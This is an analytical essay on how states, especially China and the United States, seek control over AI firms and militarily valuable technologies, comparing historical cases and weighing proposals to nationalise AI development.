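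These rules do not apply to models that companies develop but do not offer to the public in China, so they were never a way to control military AI. They came out when Chinese models were well behind American ones. Officials had softened an earlier draft, which fits the account in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) that the government wanted Chinese companies to catch up after ChatGPT's release.

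### The export catalogue

China uses its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export to keep technology from foreigners. Companies cannot export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one. In August 2020 the government added several AI technologies to the catalogue, including algorithms that recommend content by analysing users' data. The United States was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, so the change gave Beijing a say over any sale that included TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

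In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans would cover AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The licences would cover the weights, source code and architecture of any large model that meets one of three tests, set out in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

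- its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing needed to reach it, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Four models had passed the second. The third is much vaguer, because the draft does not say which body would rank the models, and a model could qualify by its efficiency or popularity. Officials would therefore have wide discretion in applying it.

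The draft would treat the same model differently depending on how it reached foreigners.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use it over the internet | No export licence needed |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence, with almost no wait |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, possibly automatic |
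| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |

The Chinese draft is looser on remote use by foreigners than Washington's June order against Anthropic, which treated such use as an export. The draft also exempts AI technology already in the public domain.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. But one of the changes took effect on 16 October, and companies must now register before exporting any of the listed technologies. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while the rules were still a draft.

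The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep dangerous tools from non-state groups, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Those aims explain the ban on malicious code better than the limits on large models, which in ChinaTalk's view are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. The same announcement covers methods for making solar panels. The ministry says these methods have defence uses, but China also has a large commercial lead in solar to protect. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the addition of battery technologies to the catalogue in July 2025 was a sign that China was confident it led the world in them.

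### Foreign takeovers and travel

Beijing had already shown that it can still act against a company that moves abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. The Chinese government reviewed the deal on security grounds and ordered Meta to undo it. If the October draft becomes law, officials could block a similar sale by refusing an export licence, because the draft covers technology that passes to a foreign owner. The Jerusalem Post reported that new investment rules also let the government review asset transfers abroad and order investors to sell shares.

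The government has also tried to keep AI researchers in the country, though most of what outsiders know about this comes from anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported a stricter rule that required some staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any trip abroad (carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Its sources said officials chose people by their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. China had long restricted nuclear scientists and executives of state companies in this way, but seldom the staff of private firms.

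In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The industry ministry did not respond to questions about either report.

A published regulation, in force since 15 September, lets the commerce ministry and other central authorities stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken export-control or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The lawyers Song and Guan, of the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that the authorities may not impose such a ban merely because of someone's job or employer. The Japanese company Timewell (2026) had found no reported use of the power by 6 November. If Bloomberg's sources are right, officials are restricting many people who have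 broken no rule, so this regulation cannot be the basis for those restrictions.

| Measure | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the United States | 2025 | Press report |
| Travel approval for some private-sector AI staff | Reported in May 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Travel approval for some of their relatives | Reported in September 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Exit bans for breaking export rules | In force since 15 September 2026 | Published regulation |
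| Registration before exporting listed AI technology | In force since 16 October 2026 | Published announcement |
| Export bans and licences for 23 AI technologies | Proposed on 16 October 2026 | Published draft |

Most of these measures followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, which put Chinese AI close to the best in the world. That July, before most of the new restrictions, Singer and Sheehan described a pattern in which Beijing uses technology to drive growth when it feels behind and reasserts control when it feels strong. But they mainly meant ideological control, and warned that China's weak economy made Beijing's next moves harder to predict. The takeover of Manus also gave officials a specific reason to worry about losing technology and talent.

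### Models with open weights

Chinese companies have continued to release strong models as weights that anyone can download, the hardest form to control. Before the October draft, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Its unnamed sources did not know when or whether the limits would take effect, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. The draft then offered automatic licences for publishing weights. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to a state broadcaster's account relayed in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

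Some companies have nevertheless become more careful. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of theirs. The timing suggests that the draft influenced them. But Alibaba had also kept a leading model closed in the spring, which Transpacifica attributed to company strategy because DeepSeek and others kept publishing theirs. Tencent's chief AI scientist gave another reason for caution, saying that models were close to being able to do real harm.

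### How far the state directs the firms

One view is that the firms' apparent freedom serves the state. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that free models spread Chinese technology despite American sanctions and give Beijing influence over the countries that build on them. A model partly funded by the Japanese government, Japan's largest when it launched in March 2026, turned out to be built on DeepSeek's, and Singapore's flagship uses Alibaba's. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new AI organisation based in Shanghai. Xi has publicly encouraged open models, and regulators have shown that they can restrain a company that grows too powerful. In 2020 they stopped Ant Group, the financial company founded by Jack Ma, from listing on the stock market, and they later forced it to restructure.

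The other view is that the firms mostly pursue their own interests while the state sets limits. The Diplomat described Beijing's approach in 2024 as more hands-off than the stakes would suggest, with the government mainly coordinating and regulating. Companies behind their American rivals had good commercial reasons to give models away, because openness won them users and trust, though it reduced their revenue. Alibaba also withheld weights in the spring while DeepSeek published them, which would be odd if both were following the same instruction.

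Open releases are consistent with both views as long as the state and the firms benefit, so cases where their interests conflict are better evidence. Meta and Manus lost a deal they both wanted, and if the travel reports are accurate, researchers who want to go abroad now have to ask permission. Nobody has produced comparable evidence of officials forcing a company to publish a model or telling it which one to build. The second view therefore describes the firms' daily business better, but the first is right that they keep this freedom only while the state allows it. Thorbecke's column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* similarly argues that with the October draft, Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so.

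## Does state demand for control rise with military value?

Beijing tightened its control over AI firms after DeepSeek showed how good Chinese models had become, which fits the claim that governments want more control as a technology's military value rises. Washington, by contrast, loosened its control over encryption in 2000. The table compares the eight cases and gives dates for the evidence of military value and for the state's main demands.

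| Case | Who built it | What showed its military value | What the state sought | Means | Who decided afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US army project with civilian scientists | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Access from 1942, use authority from 1945, denial from 1946 | State ownership, secrecy law, presidential orders | The president |
| Cryptography | Universities, firms and intelligence agencies | Codebreaking in the world wars | Denial, from the 1970s | Arms export rules, secrecy orders, requests | Mostly firms and users after 2000 |
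| Satellites | Private firms | Afghanistan, 2001 (pictures); Ukraine, 2022 (Starlink) | Denial of pictures from 1994; access to Starlink and use authority from 2023 | Licences, purchases, requests, contracts | Companies for pictures; disputed for Starshield |
| Pegasus | NSO Group | Foreign agencies' use in the 2010s | Denial to chosen buyers, under a law of 2007 | Export licences | Israel on sales, buyers on most targets |
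| Project Maven | Google, Palantir and others | Exercises in 2023 and 2024; Iran, 2026 | Access, from 2017 | Contracts | The armed forces |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Anthropic | Work on classified networks, from 2024 | Access without the supplier's limits, and use authority, from 2025 | Contract clause, threats, supply chain designation | The Pentagon, using other companies' models |
| Release of AI models | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Mythos Preview's cyber skills, April 2026 | Denial to foreigners and early access for itself, from June 2026 | Export-control letter, requests, voluntary reviews | Companies in law, though officials can delay them |
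| Chinese AI | Mostly private firms | DeepSeek's R1, early 2025 | Tighter denial, from 2025 | Export catalogue, travel limits | Firms, within limits the state sets |

Some of these dates are debatable. R1, for instance, showed general ability, and its release was not a military trial.

### Which came first

The evidence for this claim is strongest where the state had already begun to rely on a private product. Ukraine's army depended on Starlink by May 2022, and the Pentagon had a contract for the service about a year later. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov for about six months when officials asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions. President Trump signed the order on reviewing new models less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But even Starlink is a less clear example than it seems, because SpaceX itself had asked the Pentagon to take over the cost.

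In other cases, states sought control before the technology had proved its military value. The US Army took over the atomic bomb project three years before the first bomb exploded. In 1994 the Clinton administration reserved the power to restrict commercial satellite imaging, known as shutter control, seven years before commercial images mattered in an American war. Israel passed its export law before the spyware company NSO existed. The Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, in 2017, and the first troops to try the software switched it off.

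Officials surely responded to the military value they expected from the bomb. But revising the claim to be about expected value would make it fit almost any early demand for control, because somebody in government expects nearly every new technology to be useful in war.

Cryptography doesn't fit either version well. Governments had known for decades how valuable a good cipher was. But in the 1970s outsiders became able to design one, so the NSA was reacting to the loss of a near-monopoly.

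Governments have also loosened control while military value stayed high or rose. The United States stopped restricting most encryption exports in 2000 and relaxed its satellite imaging rules in 2020. As the Soviet threat grew, President Eisenhower even gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons for air defence.

States tended to demand more access to a technology and more authority over its use once their armed forces depended on it, as with Starlink and Claude. Their demands for denial followed no such pattern, and in every clear case where states loosened control towards the public or foreign buyers, the control they loosened was denial.

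### The end of GPS degradation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is another case of the state loosening control. Its satellites broadcast signals that let a receiver work out its position and the time. The US Department of Defense developed GPS for military use, and for years the government deliberately made the public signal less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability.

The government stopped degrading civilian GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) promised civilians up to ten times more accuracy. GPS had clear military value by then, since American aircraft had dropped GPS-guided bombs in the Kosovo war a year earlier. In 1996 Clinton had committed the government to ending the degradation by 2006, with yearly reviews from 2000, so he acted in the first year of reviews.

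Civilian demand was a large part of the reason. GPS had more than 4 million users, according to The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), and the government expected the market to grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion in three years. But the defense secretary also recommended the change. According to threat assessments, it would have minimal impact on national security, and the armed forces had shown that they could deny the signal in one region without affecting the rest of the world.

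A defender of the claim could therefore say that the state still wanted denial and had only found a better way to get it. This makes GPS a weaker counterexample than encryption. However, the government went further in September 2007, while it was fighting two wars. It decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature for degrading their public signals worldwide, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on the US government's GPS website.

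### What else could explain the pattern

War explains some demands for control better than a technology's general usefulness does. The Pentagon bought exclusive rights to pictures of Afghanistan from the day the bombing began, then let them lapse even though commercial satellites kept improving. Planet's restrictions likewise followed the attack on Iran. War and military value are hard to separate, because a picture of an airbase is worth more during a war. But if military value can rise and fall with each campaign, then the claim that demand for control rises with it no longer implies that control will increase steadily as a technology develops.

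Foreign availability best explains why controls loosen. American officials relaxed limits on encryption and on satellite images of Israel after foreign companies had started selling comparable products. But foreign availability doesn't always restrain officials. A Chinese model could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable, yet the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Fable for 18 days.

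The number of suppliers probably matters too. The Pentagon tolerated Google's refusal in 2018, when it had many substitutes. It punished Anthropic's refusal in 2026, when at first it had no substitute on classified networks. But AI had also become far more useful by then, which fits the claim that demand for control rises with military value, and a different administration was in charge. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed.

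Agencies also want control for their own reasons. The NSA reads foreign messages, so it opposed strong ciphers regardless of their value to the armed forces, while the Commerce Department also considers exporters' interests. Encryption rules loosened after Commerce took over licensing. State demand for control is therefore often the demand of whichever agency won the most recent dispute.

Political retaliation could explain why officials later called Anthropic a security risk instead of just buying from another company. A judge in California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, although the appeals court in Washington disagreed. But retaliation does not explain the original demand, because Hegseth wanted an "all lawful purposes" clause in every AI contract, including those with companies he had no quarrel with.

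### Ding and Dafoe's formula for strategic assets

Military value may be the wrong thing to measure. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, argue that a technology deserves attention from the highest levels of the state only when firms and individual military services would handle it badly by themselves. They put this as a formula:

**Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation**

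Importance means economic or military usefulness. An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than those making a decision, so the decision-makers tend to give it too little weight. "Nationalisation" here means the degree to which the externality helps or harms one country relative to its rivals, not state ownership.

Because the three factors are multiplied, a zero for any of them makes the result zero. An M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but most countries can easily make or buy one, so it scores 1 for importance and 0 for externality. Published basic science scores 1 for both importance and externality but 0 for the third factor, because rivals can read it too. Aircraft engines score 1 on all three. Ding and Dafoe use ones and zeros only for simplicity, and each factor can take any value in between.

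They describe three sources of externalities. In the *cumulative* logic, experience and scale make it hard for latecomers to catch up, so the private sector invests too little. In the *infrastructure* logic, the benefits spread so widely that no single firm or service will pay for them. For example, the German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but did not tell the air force. The *dependency* logic applies when a country relies on few suppliers and has no good substitute. Britain's blockade in the First World War cut Germany off from Chile, which produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, an ingredient of explosives.

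The dependency logic fits the Pentagon's position with Claude in early 2026. Importance was high because staff used the model for work on classified networks. The externality was also high because Anthropic was the only company supplying such a model there, and it would not have suffered all the harm if the armed forces had lost the model during a war. The loss would also have helped America's rivals. The externality fell in May, when Google and others agreed to supply classified networks, though AI was no less important.

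On this reading, the Pentagon was right to worry and to look for more suppliers, but excluding Anthropic made the shortage worse until the new suppliers arrived. The government handled a similar problem differently in 1988, when Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing. Officials helped negotiate a deal to keep it open. But Avtex was losing to foreign competitors and had not tried to restrict how the government used its fibre.

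Ding and Dafoe find that American officials often confused importance with a need for intervention. In 1986 the government treated the whole machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports. New suppliers in countries such as Belgium and Spain would have reduced American dependence on Japan, but the limits held them back. The common claim that state demand for control rises with military value can lead to the same mistake.

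The formula is advice about what governments should attend to, so it can't show what they actually do. Governments can also tightly control a technology that scores low. They license machine guns strictly to keep them from criminals, and Ding and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons may score low once a state has taken every externality into account.

### How well Leung's model did

Leung's model predicts that as a technology matures, the state will both depend on firms more and restrict them more. Military value is only one of the factors behind this prediction. Leung compared the model with the histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography and concluded that it performed well overall. In her tables, she scores seven predictions about relations between the state, firms and researchers for each technology, and 16 of the 21 results match the model. All nine results about cooperation match,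 such as the state's growing dependence on commercial products, but only seven of the twelve about conflict do.

Cryptography was the only field in which firms faced a public backlash for selling to the state, and biotechnology was the only one in which researchers clashed with firms over ethics. In aerospace, the state had no visible conflict with researchers over sharing knowledge, because most researchers worked for the state or its contractors.

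Leung attributed these misses to three factors the model had left out. The first is whether a technology began as a military or a civilian project, which affects what the state initially wants from it. The second is how much the industry relies on the state as a customer. Aerospace companies, for example, could hardly survive without government contracts. The third is how visible companies are to the public, because those that people rarely notice can ignore criticism that worries Apple or Google. An early treaty against biological weapons also discouraged states from seeking military leadership in biotechnology for decades. This is further evidence against the common claim, because the technology's military potential did not produce a matching demand for access.

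Her scoring is generous on cryptography, which she counts as a match for the prediction that the state increasingly stops firms from spreading technology. She also writes that firms appeared to have won looser export controls by 2000. Her single upward arrow for 50 years hides this reversal, which matters most for the claim about military value. The test was also easier than the score suggests, because she had refined the model using the same three cases.

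### Her forecasts for AI

The forecasts are a fairer test because they were made before the events. Leung predicted in 2019 that the government would use export controls on AI, and in June 2026 it did. This was a fairly safe prediction, since the Commerce Department had announced in November 2018 that it might control "emerging technologies", and AI had the longest section in its list. She also expected such controls to work poorly on software and to anger firms and researchers, which fits the Fable episode quite well.

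She was right that AI firms would come under more pressure to serve national defence, but she expected much of it to come through legislation. Congress has passed little, and officials have instead relied on contract terms, old statutes, a letter to one company and informal requests. She also correctly predicted that the industry would split over military work, but she thought the willing sellers would mostly be less visible defence contractors, and they came to include Google and OpenAI.

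Cases beyond Project Maven also support Leung's forecast that researchers would lose influence. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models, a kind of restriction Leung had named. She had also named review of research before publication, which the NSA's reported request to the AI companies resembles.

But the distinction between researchers and firms has become less clear since she wrote. Her thesis cites a 2016 paper on AI safety whose first author was Dario Amodei. Ten years later he ran the company that refused the Pentagon's terms. His influence came from owning a product the state wanted, so under the model it would count as a firm's influence, even though he objected partly as a researcher.

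### A sample of famous disputes

All eight cases in the table are well known because somebody fought over them, which biases the sample. If an army buys a useful technology and nobody objects, there is no lawsuit, leak or petition for a historian to find. The cases can show how disputes over control unfold, but not how often a rise in military value leads to one.

A better test would choose technologies for their military value first and look for state demands afterwards. In its critical technology plans of 1989 to 1992, which Ding and Dafoe describe, the Pentagon named twenty technologies it considered essential to the long-term superiority of American weapons. A researcher could trace what the government later demanded of each.

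The answer would depend on which technologies are judged militarily valuable, and that judgement is contestable. When Leung selected her cases, she rated the security relevance of microprocessors as low. But Ding and Dafoe, writing about a year later, treat chips as strategic in all three of the senses they give the word, partly because so many weapons need them.

### Should the state own AI development?

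In 2026 several writers proposed that governments go beyond contracts and licences and nationalise AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted with. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May for nationalising parts of the industry, according to The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*. They compare AI to nuclear technology, which can power a city or destroy it. They also fear that a few companies will turn economic power into political power, and think the public deserves a share of the profits because it paid for much of the early research.

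Khanna (2026) argues against nationalising AI. He says a state can fence off a reactor and inspect a uranium plant, but AI is code and know-how that has already spread to millions of laptops. He would rather have the state act as a referee. This is a good objection to nationalising AI in general, but it is weaker against nationalising only the most advanced models, whose weights a few companies still keep on their own servers.

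In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer makes a more historical objection. He writes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. But such calls can be familiar and still be right, and few people think that private companies should have owned the atomic bomb.

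Some executives take the possibility of nationalisation seriously. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Palantir's Alex Karp warned that an industry that took white-collar jobs and snubbed the military would be nationalised. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it "might be better" if a government project built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental work, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes both.

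A government might be able to take control of leading AI development without buying out any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a president could use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to a state project that nobody else could train a leading model, though she notes that the legality is contested. She takes no side on whether to centralise, but mentions a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their models from foreign spies without government help. That finding supports helping companies with security, which a government can do without owning them.

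Her main concern is keeping such a project from becoming reckless. She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. These checks would matter more than they do now, because a state that owned the project would be judging the safety of its own work. But they might not last, since civilian custody of the bomb was also written into law and gave way within about a decade.

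Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation has already begun in smaller steps, such as export controls, dependence on government contracts and the US government's stake in Intel. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Kalash favours small, non-voting stakes whose returns would go into a public fund. These would answer the complaint about unfair profits, but without votes the government couldn't decide how a model is used. The stakes would also give the government a financial reason to regulate the companies leniently.

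Full state ownership would end disputes like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because no supplier would be left to object. Losing that check would matter most for surveillance of citizens, where the law would have to be much stronger to make up for it.

National ownership would also not stop a race between states. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They suggest reconsidering an international monopoly, which would need less intrusive monitoring than a ban that each country promised to obey, though countries might have to give up some sovereignty. They think it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly or a non-proliferation treaty is more feasible. The Baruch Plan proposed such a monopoly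 in 1946 but failed within months, even though only one country had the bomb at the time.
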